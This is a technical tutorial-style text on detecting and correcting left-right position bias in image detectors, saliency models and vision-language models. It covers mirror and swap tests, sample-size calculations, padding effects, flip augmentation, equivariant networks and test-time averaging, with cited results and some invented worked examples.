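A tester can start by counting, for each category, how many box centers lie in each half of the training images. Zheng and colleagues counted centers in an 11 × 11 grid for the training and test images of five datasets. An odd number of columns is convenient because the middle column straddles the midline and every other column can be compared with its mirror image on the opposite side.

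Chance alone typically shifts the share of boxes on the left by 0.5/√n, where n is the number of boxes. For 10,000 boxes, that is half a percentage point. The variation is larger if many boxes come from the same photographs.

The count shows only what a model could have learned from the data. The tester also has to check the training settings, because if the training program mirrors half the images at random, the model receives balanced positions even when the stored dataset is lopsided.

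### Average outputs and blank images

The next test averages the model's output over many images. For a saliency model, this gives one average map, and the tester compares each location with its mirror position. If the map has higher values on the left, the photographs could still be the cause. Adding the mirror image of every photograph rules this out, and an equivariant model must then produce a symmetric average map.

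A blank image is its own mirror image, so a single one is enough to test for a side preference. Random noise also works if the tester averages over many samples, since a noise image is as likely as its mirror image. Most detectors output no boxes on such inputs, so the tester has to read their scores before the confidence threshold is applied.

A blank image shows a model's default answer, which may have little to do with its errors on photographs. Cui and colleagues used a blank gray image and also reversed the position code. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 53.0% of left-right answers matched the answer to the blank image and stayed the same when the code was reversed. Those answers probably depend little on the picture. But the researchers point out that a blank image can't reveal the errors that depend on the particular pair of objects.

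Ties can also distort the result. Cui and colleagues ran most of their tests in a number format with only two or three significant digits, so two options sometimes received equal scores. This happened in 6.1% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's results. The program then chose the first option, which was always "left" on left-right questions. Removing the tied questions barely changed their main results, but they could only know that by checking for ties.

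### The mirror test

In a mirror test, the tester runs the model on an image and its mirror image, flips the second output back and compares the two. For each object, let δ be its score when it is on the left minus its score when it is on the right. The average of |δ| measures the model's inconsistency, and the average of δ measures its side preference. If four objects have δ values of 0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, the model's inconsistency is 0.2, but it has no side preference on average.

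Some inconsistency is normal, because a network with ordinary filters can give every object a different score after mirroring without favoring a side.

A consistent difference is stronger evidence, but position may not be the cause, because mirroring also reverses the direction objects face. For example, a dog on the left facing right appears on the right facing left in the mirror image. If its score drops, the detector may do worse on the right side or may do worse with dogs that face left.

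Cui and colleagues separated the effect of position from that of appearance in vision-language models. In one test, they reversed the position code and left the picture unchanged. In another, they mirrored the pixels and then reversed the position code, so every object looked mirrored but the image encoder received its original position. Compared with the fully mirrored photograph, where the objects look the same but their positions are also mirrored, this changed the answer on 84.1% of the left-right questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 91.4% for Qwen3-VL-4B. The answers therefore mostly followed position rather than appearance.

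This method requires access to the model's internals, and it affects more than how the model processes left and right. When a model had to read a single printed word with the position code reversed, its accuracy fell to zero.

### Mirroring as a metamorphic test

Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. They use it when they don't know the correct output for an input but do know how the output should change when the input changes.

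Wang (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, built a tool called MetaOD that inserts an extra object into a photograph. The detector should then report the same objects as before, apart from the new one. MetaOD found tens of thousands of violations of this rule in four commercial detection services and four pretrained models. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) describes tests that transform the whole image and require the detector's boxes to move with it. The tests used 5,000 COCO validation images and a TensorFlow detector trained on COCO.

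These studies show that detectors often fail simple consistency checks, but a violation of MetaOD's rule doesn't indicate a preference for the left or right. A tester could adapt MetaOD by inserting the same object at two mirrored positions in turn and comparing how often the detector finds it.

### Measures of learned equivariance

Other researchers have measured how much symmetry networks learn internally during training. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) reports that AlexNet, an early image classifier, becomes largely invariant to horizontal flips by its third or fourth convolutional layer. It is much less invariant to vertical flips, which were not part of its training.

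Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, trained two small classifiers and examined their filters. In a flip-equivariant layer, each filter is either symmetric or has a mirrored twin, so they searched for the best twin of each of the 64 filters in the first layer. The network trained with flip augmentation came quite close to this structure. The other, whose training also penalized different outputs for an image and its mirror image, came closer still.

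This is good evidence that flip augmentation affects a network's internal structure as well as its outputs. But these networks only classified images, a task that doesn't require tracking which side things are on. Bökman and Kahl also show that a network can be equivariant as a whole even if its layers are not, so inspecting filters can't replace testing the final output.

*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) presents a measure that testers can use without knowing how a network's internal features should change when an image is transformed. It calculates how similar the features of a set of images are to one another, does the same for the transformed images, and compares the two patterns. A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance, provided the correct change in features would preserve the distances between them. In the paper's experiments, mainly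 on rotations, augmentation usually raised the score but did not guarantee equivariance.

A score of 1 would not rule out a side preference. Suppose a detector scores the left and right objects on their content, then always adds 0.405 to the left score. Mirroring the image swaps the two content scores, but the left one still gets the extra 0.405. The outputs before and after mirroring differ only by a swap and a constant shift, neither of which affects the measure. The detector would therefore score 1 even though it chooses the left object whenever the content scores tie.

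Some measures don't apply to mirroring. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), for example, measures how strongly a network reacts to infinitesimal transformations, but no series of small shifts or rotations turns a photograph into its mirror image.

A model that treats left and right equally can also still treat the center and the border differently. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, trained classifiers three times with each kind of augmentation and measured how consistently their features moved when the image content shifted. Random cropping improved this consistency, but horizontal flips had no significant effect.

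### The swap test

A swap test changes where an object is without changing how it looks. The tester puts object A on the left and object B on the right, records which one the model chooses, then swaps them without mirroring either, so a face that looked to the right still does. The background should be plain or symmetric, because otherwise each object's surroundings change along with its position.

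Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs, each shown both ways:

| Choice across the two layouts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Object A both times | 420 |
| Object B both times | 380 |
| Whatever is on the left both times | 140 |
| Whatever is on the right both times | 60 |

Position determined the model's choice in 200 pairs (20%), and the model chose the left side in 140 of these (70%). With no side preference, we would expect about 100 left choices, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25) = 7.1. The observed count is z = 40/7.1, or about 5.7 standard deviations, from an even split, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance.

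Yet only 54% of all choices were left. The 800 pairs in which the choice followed an object each produced one left and one right choice, and the 140 pairs in which the choice stayed left produced 280 left choices, so 1,080 of the 2,000 choices were left. If the tester had shown each pair only once, in random order, we would expect 540 left choices out of 1,000, with a z of only about 2.5. Showing both layouts makes the preference easier to detect because the differences between the objects cancel out.

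A fixed advantage for the left cannot explain the 60 pairs that stayed right, because it would make every pair decided by place go left. Something else must have affected these choices, such as random variation in the model's answers or an interaction between an object and its surroundings. If this cause produced about as many extra left choices as right ones, it explains 60 of the 140 pairs that stayed left. The remaining 80 pairs, or 8% of the total, are a fair estimate of how often the side preference changed the outcome.

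If a detector reports both objects instead of choosing one, the tester can lower the contrast until it starts missing objects, then compare how often it misses them on each side.

A different test asks a question about a picture twice, swapping the names of the two objects the second time. A vision-language model that answers "left" both times may have a bias toward that answer, but Cui and colleagues note that it may also be ignoring the second-named object and reporting which half of the picture the first-named object is in. If both objects are in the left half, such a model answers "left" twice without preferring either the word or the side.

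### How many trials are enough?

Small tests miss small preferences. Suppose the true share of left choices is p, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting that it differs from 50%, using the usual 5% limit for false alarms. The number of independent trials needed is approximately

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

| True share of left choices | Independent trials needed |
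|---|---|
| 51% | 19,620 |
| 52% | 4,904 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

Halving a preference's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. A test with 200 pictures would usually detect a 60% preference but miss a 55% one.

In a swap test, only the pairs decided by position count as trials. If 70% of those favor the left, the tester needs 47 of them to detect the preference. If position decides 20% of all pairs, getting 47 takes about 235 pairs. Position decides more pairs when the objects are closely matched, so using nearly identical objects reduces the total needed.

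The trials also have to be independent. If a thousand pairs reuse the same 20 faces, an oddity in one face affects about 100 pairs. One solution is to use each face in only one pair, and another is to resample whole faces, rather than pairs, when estimating the uncertainty.

### Accuracy by strip on a mirrored test set

The tests so far measure choices and scores. A tester can check whether a detector also has a side performance gap by calculating zone precision in vertical strips, first on the original test set and then on a mirrored copy.

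Let g₁ be the left strip's score minus the right strip's score on the original images, and let g₂ be the same difference on the mirrored ones, with left and right always referring to the frame. A weakness tied to the frame stays where it is, while a difference in the objects' difficulty changes sides. If the two effects add together,

effect of place = (g₁ + g₂)/2 and effect of the objects = (g₁ − g₂)/2.

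Zheng and colleagues tested a detector on photographs of safety helmets. It scored 54.0 at the far left and 47.3 at the far right, so g₁ is 6.7. If it scored 50.0 at the far left and 51.3 at the far right on mirrored copies of the photographs (these two figures are invented), g₂ would be −1.3. Place would then account for 2.7 points of the original gap, and the other 4.0 would come from easier objects on the left of the original photographs.

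This calculation can still attribute a gap to place when appearance causes it. Suppose that people in the test photographs usually face the middle of the frame, and the detector is better at finding people who face right. People on the left mostly face right, so the detector does better there. Mirroring moves the people on the right, who mostly face left, to the left side and makes them face right. The detector therefore does better on the left again, and the formula attributes the whole gap to place. Pasting the same people into both sides without mirroring them would show that the detector responds to the direction they face.

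### Is it the network or the code around it?

After establishing a side preference, the tester can check without retraining whether it comes from the network or from the surrounding program, which resizes the image and picks the final answer. The tester mirrors the image just before it enters the network and mirrors the output right after it leaves, keeping the rest of the program unchanged.

If the network favored the left, the whole program will now favor the right. If the program still favors the left, the cause is in the code around the network, for instance in how it breaks ties. The test pairs should look much the same when mirrored, because otherwise the network may react to their changed appearance.

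### Retraining on a mirrored dataset

To test whether a model's side preference comes from its training data, a developer can mirror every training image and its annotations, then retrain the model with the same code. If the data caused the preference, the retrained model should favor the opposite side. If it still favors the original side, the cause is probably the architecture, the code, or pretrained weights.

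If the architecture and code treat the two sides alike and training starts from random weights, training on the mirrored dataset is as likely to produce the mirror twin of a given network as training on the original dataset is to produce the network itself. The average side preference over many runs must therefore be the same size for both datasets but opposite in direction.

The random starting weights and the order of the images can create a side preference by chance, so developers should train the model several times on each version of the dataset. Each run should use a different seed, the number that controls this randomness. If each run were equally likely to lean left or right, three runs would all lean the same way one time in four, and six runs one time in 32.

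Both sources can also contribute at once. Let b₁ be the average preference for the left after ordinary training and b₂ the average after training on mirrored data. The data then contributes (b₁ − b₂)/2, and everything else contributes (b₁ + b₂)/2. Suppose the model favors the left in 70% of the swap-test pairs whose result depends on position after ordinary training, and in 38% after mirrored training. Measured in percentage points from an even split, b₁ is 20 and b₂ is −12, so the data would account for 16 points and other causes for 4.

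Zheng and colleagues came close to this design when they trained detectors without objects from one half of the image. By the same calculation, the training data account for about 14 points of the gap between the sides. Everything else accounts for about one point, which could be chance.

The comparison is uninformative if the original training already mirrored images at random with probability 0.5, because both versions of the dataset then give the model the same mixture. A preference that recurs with every seed must then have another cause. The test images can also favor one of the models, because a model trained on mirrored photographs has learned mirrored writing and, as Lin and colleagues showed, perhaps mirrored traces of image compression. A swap test with plain, symmetric objects is fairer to both models than one with ordinary photographs.

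### When a pretrained backbone confuses the result

Most developers start with a backbone, a network that someone else has already trained to extract features from images, and continue training it on their own data. Mirroring their own data doesn't change the images the backbone was originally trained on. If the backbone already had a left preference, that preference can survive the retraining, and a developer might wrongly attribute it to the architecture. Zheng and colleagues list pretraining data as a possible cause of uneven performance that they had not investigated.

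*Padding Aware Neurons* suggests that such inheritance is common. It estimates that units that specialize in detecting the padding at the image border make up at least 1.5 to 3% of the convolutional filters in deep networks, and found them in popular backbones. It argues that later models probably inherit these units as long as they keep zero padding. The units don't by themselves make a model prefer one side.

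A backbone can also have an asymmetry that did not come from its training images. Lin and colleagues point out that developers often train ImageNet classifiers with random flips, which should make the classifiers largely insensitive to mirroring. But Alsallakh and colleagues traced lopsided filters to uneven padding, and these filters stay in the backbone even if a later developer chooses an image size that pads both sides equally.

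Training from random weights would remove the backbone's influence, but it may need more data than the developer has. A less demanding option is to mirror the backbone too. In a convolutional network, reversing every filter from left to right produces a mirrored copy of the network, if the padding is the same on both sides. Bökman and Kahl made such a copy of ResNet-50 for another purpose, to average its weights with those of the original. In a vision transformer with a learned position table, the developer would also have to reverse the table's column order.

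The developer can then retrain on mirrored data twice, once with the ordinary backbone and once with the mirrored one:

| Preference with ordinary backbone | Preference with mirrored backbone | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses | Reverses | The developer's own training data |
| Stays | Reverses | The backbone |
| Stays | Stays | The architecture or the code |

If the preference remains in both cases, the developer can change one part of the design at a time, first using an input size that applies the padding evenly and then trying a different kind of padding. Each change requires new training runs with several seeds.

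## How can a side preference be corrected?

Developers can correct a side preference by changing the training data, the training procedure, the network's design or the final output. The right choice depends on the cause. Several well-known remedies for spatial bias affect only the difference between center and border.

### Mirroring the training images

Flip augmentation is the cheapest remedy for uneven data. If π(u) is how often the stored images have an object at horizontal position u, mirroring half of them at random changes this to

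π′(u) = [π(u) + π(−u)]/2,

which is the same at u and −u. If 6% of images have a dog at −0.5 and 4% have one at 0.5, both figures become 5%.

Flipping images horizontally doesn't correct an imbalance between the center and the border, because every object stays the same distance from the middle. A dog 50 pixels from the left edge moves to 50 pixels from the right edge, so a dataset with ten times as many dogs in the center as near the border keeps that ratio after flipping.

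Flipping images can also leave a link between a person's position and the direction they face. If people on the left of the frame mostly face right and people on the right mostly face left, the flipped images have the same pattern. A detector could still learn to score a right-facing person higher on the left than on the right.

For vision-language models, the program must also swap "left" and "right" in questions and answers. Each answer to a given left-right question then appears equally often, which removes one possible cause of a model's preference for the word "left".

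### When mirroring does harm

Flip augmentation doubles the effective number of training examples, as Lin and colleagues point out, but it introduces errors where mirrored images are less likely than the originals.

When training pictures are mirrored, labels that name a side cause the most avoidable errors. A mirrored picture of a left hand shows a right hand, so keeping the label "left hand" makes it wrong. If half the pictures are mirrored this way, left and right hands each appear under both labels equally often, and the network can't learn to tell them apart. Swapping "left" and "right" in the labels of the mirrored pictures fixes this.

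Swapping labels when images are flipped doesn't help with text, because a mirrored "b" looks like a "d" and most mirrored letters aren't letters. A text reader trained with flipped images has to learn shapes it will never encounter in use, and it may confuse real letters such as "b" and "d".

If a mirrored chest X-ray keeps the label "normal", the network learns to ignore a heart on the wrong side, which a doctor would want to know about.

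Training on mirrored street scenes from Paris helps a detector that will also be used in London, where traffic drives on the left. If the detector will only be used in Paris, mirroring removes a reliable cue about where to expect oncoming cars.

### Moving, pasting and resampling

If mirroring would do harm, a developer can move objects without reversing them, but small random shifts won't correct the imbalance. An object a quarter of the way across the image can move by up to a quarter of the image's width in either direction without leaving the left half. So if 60% of objects start in the left half, about 60% will still be there after small shifts.

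Shifting training images can still help a detector near the border. Szabó and Horváth (2021), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, retrained Mask R-CNN on shifted COCO images. In each image, they chose one object at random and shifted the whole image toward the border nearest that object until its bounding box touched the edge. Whatever left the frame on one side reappeared on the other. They tested the detector on the original images and on images shifted the same way.

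| Training images | AP on original test images | AP on shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6 | 15.6 |
| Shifted | 31.7 | 28.4 |

The retrained detector gained 12.8 points on shifted images and lost 1.9 on ordinary ones. Part of the gain probably comes from training on images with the seams that wrapping creates, since the test images had them too. This procedure also can't correct a left-right imbalance, because it never moves an object on the left to the right edge.

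Shifting each image sideways by a random amount, up to its full width, and wrapping it around would make every horizontal position equally likely. This keeps text readable, but it cuts some objects in two and separates others from their surroundings. Random crops avoid the seam where the original edges meet, but they often remove the edges of the photograph, where the rare examples are.

Pasting is more precise because the developer chooses where each new object goes. The best evidence that it works comes from Li and colleagues' experiments with icons on screenshots, where adding examples to an underrepresented region largely removed the weakness there. Pasting into photographs is harder because the pasted object can have visible edges or the wrong lighting. If pasted dogs appear only on the right, the network may learn to detect signs of pasting there instead of dogs. Pasting some dogs on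 the left too, along with pieces of background on both sides, makes this shortcut less useful.

Resampling needs no editing. The training program simply draws images with objects on the rare side more often. The cost depends on how uneven the data are. If a share p of n images has the object on one side, balancing the sides leaves an effective sample of about

n × 4p(1 − p).

If 1,000 images are split 60/40 between the two sides, resampling them to equal proportions gives an effective sample size of 960, so almost nothing is lost. With a 95/5 split, it falls to 190, because the network sees the same 50 images repeatedly. Resampling is also awkward when images contain several objects, since repeating a picture for the dog on its right also repeats the car on its left. Weighting each object's loss separately avoids this problem.

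### Giving rare zones more weight

Zheng and colleagues changed how training treats objects near the border, an approach they call spatial equilibrium learning. It has two versions, both based on a weight that is 0 at the center of the image and 1 at its border:

α(x, y) = 2 max{|x − W/2|/W, |y − H/2|/H},

where W and H are the image's width and height.

The first version, spatial equilibrium label assignment (SELA), changes which predictions count as positive samples. Detectors such as GFocal start from a grid of preset boxes. A preset box normally becomes a positive sample if its overlap with an annotated box, IoU, is at least a threshold t. SELA lowers the threshold toward the border:

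IoU ≥ t − γα(x, y).

If t is 0.5 and γ is 0.2, a preset box at the center still needs an overlap of 0.5, but one at the border needs only 0.3. Objects near the border therefore get more positive samples.

The second version leaves the samples unchanged and multiplies their loss by 1 + γα(x, y), so errors near the border count up to 20% more when γ is 0.2. The table shows each score before and after the change, with the variance taken across five nested zones.

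| Dataset and detector | Version | AP | Variance of ZP | Outermost ring | Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, GFocal | SELA | 52.2 → 52.8 | 53.6 → 37.7 | 34.3 → 37.6 | 56.1 → 55.4 |
| COCO, GFocal | SELA | 40.1 → 40.3 | 16.9 → 14.4 | 31.1 → 31.2 | 43.8 → 42.9 |
| Fruit, GFocal | SELA | 76.6 → 77.0 | 56.2 → 33.6 | 60.8 → 65.7 | 83.8 → 82.7 |
| VOC, GFocal | Loss | 52.2 → 52.5 | 53.6 → 41.6 | 34.3 → 37.1 | 56.1 → 56.0 |
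| VOC, DINO | Loss | 61.5 → 61.7 | 47.6 → 46.7 | 47.1 → 47.4 | 66.2 → 66.3 |

On VOC and the fruit images, detection near the border improved considerably. On COCO, the variance fell mainly because detection at the center got worse, so the lower variance there is a poor reason to adopt the method. Results hardly changed for DINO, a detector related to DETR (unrelated to the DINO image encoders). Zheng and colleagues suggest that DINO has few positive samples to reweight because it matches each object to a single prediction.

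The small gains in AP don't seem to come from the spatial weighting. In their earlier paper, Zheng and colleagues also tested lowering the threshold by the same amount everywhere. Both methods raised AP on VOC from 51.9 to 52.5, but the variance fell from 49.4 to only 49.1 with the uniform reduction, compared with 37.9 with SELA. More positive samples probably raised AP, and their placement evened out performance across the zones.

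SELA can't correct a left-right gap as it stands, because it gives objects at mirrored positions, x and W − x, the same weight α. The earlier paper mentions that a developer could design a skewed weight for skewed data, but leaves this to future research.

We can work out what such a weight would do under plain cross-entropy. Let q again be the share of examples with the same content and position that contain an object, and multiply the loss on those positive examples by w:

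L = −wq log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

If positive examples are weighted by w, the loss is lowest when p/(1 − p) = wq/(1 − q), where p is the predicted probability and q is the true one. The best score, log(p/(1 − p)), therefore rises by log w. In the 60/40 example, weighting positive examples on the right by 1.5 adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 to the score there and cancels the left's advantage. Applying the same weight to negative examples as well would leave the best score unchanged. If the program already mirrors half the images, the data are balanced, and weighting one side's positive examples more heavily would create a side preference.

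### Changing the padding

If a preference comes from uneven padding, the simplest remedy is an input size that makes every shrinking layer use the padding on both sides. Alsallakh and colleagues give the condition for each such layer:

w_in = s(w_out − 1) + k − 2p,

where w_in and w_out are the widths before and after the layer, s is the stride, k the filter's width and p the padding on each side. For ResNet, this leads to widths of the form 32a + 1, so a developer who uses 640-pixel images would change to 641. VGG shrinks its feature maps with unpadded 2 × 2 windows, so it needs a multiple of 32, and 224 is right while 225 is wrong.

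Alternating the padded side from one downsampling layer to the next is less effective. It evens out how much each side of the image contributes to the output, but the learned filters stay lopsided.

Another remedy is to replace the zeros used for padding. Alsallakh and colleagues found that filters became highly symmetric with circular padding, even with 224-pixel images. In their traffic-light detector, padding with mirrored pixels raised AP from 49.6 to 57.0 at an overlap threshold of 0.50 and from 3.7 to 8.4 at 0.75. But zero padding can make training and inference up to 50% faster than the alternatives.

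Szabó and Horváth got their most striking result with circular padding. On 100 ImageNet photographs that they had shifted to put the object at the border, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 5% correctly, and a ResNet-50 with circular padding classified 65% correctly. On the normal test set, the ordinary network scored 72.1% and the one with circular padding 71.8%. But the shift moved whatever left one edge of the photograph to the opposite edge, and circular padding treats opposite edges as joined, so for the network with circular padding the shifted photograph was almost the same input as the original.

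Their test with handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds is fairer, because nothing wrapped around. With zero padding, networks trained on digits near the center had an average loss about 16,000 times higher on digits near the edge. With circular padding, the loss at the edge was less than three times that at the center, even when training digits appeared only in the central tenth of the width and height. However, the task was very easy, and these results compare center with border rather than left with right.

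Full convolution, which uses the wider margin of zeros that Kayhan and van Gemert tested, adds two columns to the feature map at each layer if the filter is three pixels wide. This increases memory use in deep networks. When Zheng and colleagues used it in GFocal's final layers, the variance across zones fell from 16.9 to 12.4, but no zone improved and overall AP fell by 1.5 points, so it is a poor choice for most users.

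*Padding Aware Neurons* proposes inserting random rows and columns of padding into the training images, without changing the network. Zeros would then no longer be a reliable sign of the border. However, the inserted padding is an imperfect imitation because, as Szabó and Horváth note, black pixels in the input can take other values after the first layer, while real padding is zero at every layer.

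### Building the symmetry into the network

A flip-equivariant network can't have a side preference that stays in place when the image is mirrored. *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks* describes one way to build such a network, which is to use only symmetric filters and average the final feature map over all positions. This design is too restrictive for some tasks, because the network can't tell an arrow pointing left from one pointing right.

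The two kinds of filters that Bökman and colleagues use in the first layer preserve this information. Their later layers keep the features that stay the same under mirroring, x₊, apart from those that change sign, x₋. An ordinary linear layer would calculate the new unchanging features as

y₊ = Ax₊ + Bx₋.

Mirroring turns y₊ = Ax₊ + Bx₋ into Ax₊ − Bx₋, which equals y₊ for every input only if B is zero. Likewise, the new sign-changing features can't depend on x₊. The layer therefore splits into two separate parts, each with half the inputs and half the outputs. Each part needs a quarter of the original multiplications, so the layer needs half as many in total.

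They tested the idea on ImageNet classification with three families of networks, including vision transformers (ViT) and the convolutional ConvNeXt. The letters H, L, B and S indicate model size, from largest to smallest.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, equivariant | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H | 84.6% | 84.4% | 168.0 → 87.3 |
| ViT-B | 83.1% | 82.2% | 17.7 → 9.3 |
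| ViT-S | 80.4% | Training failed | 4.7 → 2.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 82.6% | 82.6% | 60.0 → 30.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 79.7% | 76.8% | 4.3 → 2.3 |

Large equivariant networks match the accuracy of ordinary ones with about half the computation, but small ones are less accurate and ran slower despite needing fewer operations. Bökman and colleagues used training settings designed for the ordinary networks, which have twice as many parameters, and trained each model only once. Better settings might reduce the loss of accuracy.

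Their best result, 85.0%, came from a ViT-H in which only the first half of the layers was equivariant. Such a hybrid is not guaranteed to be neutral, because the later layers can learn a side preference.

An object detector would need a different final layer from the published classifiers. They classify using only the features that stay the same when the image is mirrored, but a detector must also output how far a box lies to the left or right of a grid point, and that number must change sign under mirroring. The input size must also be chosen so that both sides are padded equally, because the downsampling layers are otherwise only approximately equivariant, as Bökman and Kahl note.

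### Averaging over the mirror image

A developer who can't retrain the model can run it on both the image and its mirror image and use the average introduced earlier,

h(x) = [f(x) + M f(Mx)]/2,

which is exactly flip-equivariant. To prove this, put Mx into the formula. Since mirroring twice restores the original, this gives

h(Mx) = [f(Mx) + M f(x)]/2,

and mirroring h(x) gives

M h(x) = [M f(x) + f(Mx)]/2.

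A side preference can be corrected by averaging a model's scores on an image and its mirror image, matching each position u, measured horizontally from the center, with −u in the mirror image. If f is the original model and h is the averaged one, then h gives an object the same score in both images, whatever f is. If f adds b(u) to the score of anything at position u, then h adds [b(u) + b(−u)]/2. This is the same at u and −u, so the side preference cancels out, but any center bias remains.

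The program has to average the scores before it chooses a winner or applies a confidence threshold. If it chose first, an image with two identical faces could produce the left face in one run and the right face in the other, leaving no scores to average. For a detector, the program can average the score maps or match up the boxes from the two runs.

Averaging the outputs for an image and its mirror image doubles the computation. Mirroring each image at random, running the model once and flipping the output back avoids the second run. Identical objects on the left and right then score higher equally often, but the result in each case still depends on position, and the same image can give different results on different runs.

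Neither averaging nor an equivariant network guarantees neutrality on real photographs. Lin and colleagues showed that networks can often recognize a mirrored photograph. Suppose a shop sign shows that a picture is in its original orientation, and the original training pictures had more objects on the left. A network trained with flips could then favor the left in originals and the right in mirrored copies. This behavior is equivariant, so averaging doesn't change it. A swap test on ordinary photographs would detect it, but a mirror test doesn't. No one seems to have measured how common this is.

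Two identical faces in a perfectly symmetric image still get the same score. The program should collect every candidate whose score equals the maximum, allowing for rounding, and pick one at random. Saving that choice with the picture keeps the result the same when someone reloads the picture.

### Removing the prior, or keeping it

Some saliency models have a separate term for where viewers tend to look, w log c(u). Removing it means subtracting this term from the log probabilities, or equivalently dividing the saliency map by c(u)^w and rescaling it. To remove only the preference for one side, a developer can replace log c(u) with

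[log c(u) + log c(−u)]/2,

which keeps the center bias. The content score may still contain some of the viewers' habits, because the network learned it from the same fixations.

A saliency model without its prior can look worse than it is. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) notes that some benchmarks add a center bias to every model before scoring. It recommends that benchmarks state whether models are expected to include the bias or the benchmark will account for it.

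For a detector whose score is the sum of content and prior, the general correction replaces the training prior with one that fits the place of use:

new score = old score − log[π(u)/(1 − π(u))] + log[π*(u)/(1 − π*(u))],

where π*(u) is how often objects will appear at u in use. If both sides will be equally common, the 60/40 detector should lose its advantage of 0.405 for the left. If the split in use will also be 60/40, the correction is zero.

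Keeping the prior makes sense if the imbalance is real and errors on both sides matter equally. In the earlier example with blurred objects, at a separation of 1, the 60/40 classifier finds 82% of objects on the left and 54% on the right with its prior, compared with 69% on each side without it. The prior raises overall accuracy from 69.1% to 70.5% where objects have the same 60/40 split, but lowers it to 67.8% where they are evenly split.

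Whether to correct a side preference depends on what the model is used for. If most parts appear on the left of a factory camera's image, the detector could reasonably keep its preference for that side, which adds 1.4 points of accuracy. A pedestrian detector in a car should not keep it, because it would miss far more pedestrians on the right. A model that predicts where people will look on a poster should reproduce its viewers' habits, but there is no reason for a program that crops photographs to favor people on one side.

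### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | Cost | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| More objects on one side, and mirroring is harmless | Flip augmentation with exchanged labels | Very little | Swap test |
| More objects on one side, but mirroring does harm | Resampling or pasting | Repeated images or visible seams | Weighted count of boxes per side, then a swap test |
| Too few objects near the border | Shifts toward the border, or SELA | 1.9 points of AP for shifts on COCO; a weaker center for SELA | ZP in nested rings |
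| Uneven padding | An input size that pads both sides equally, or mirrored pixels instead of zeros | Retraining, and slower operation without zeros | Swap test over several training runs |
| A preference in a model that the developer can't retrain | Averaging over the mirror image | Twice the computation | Mirror test, then a swap test on photographs |
| A lopsided prior in a saliency model | A symmetric prior | Slightly worse prediction of real gaze | Average map over photographs and their mirror images |
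| A fixed rule for breaking ties | Random choice among equal scores | Saving the choice for each picture | Repeated runs on a symmetric image |
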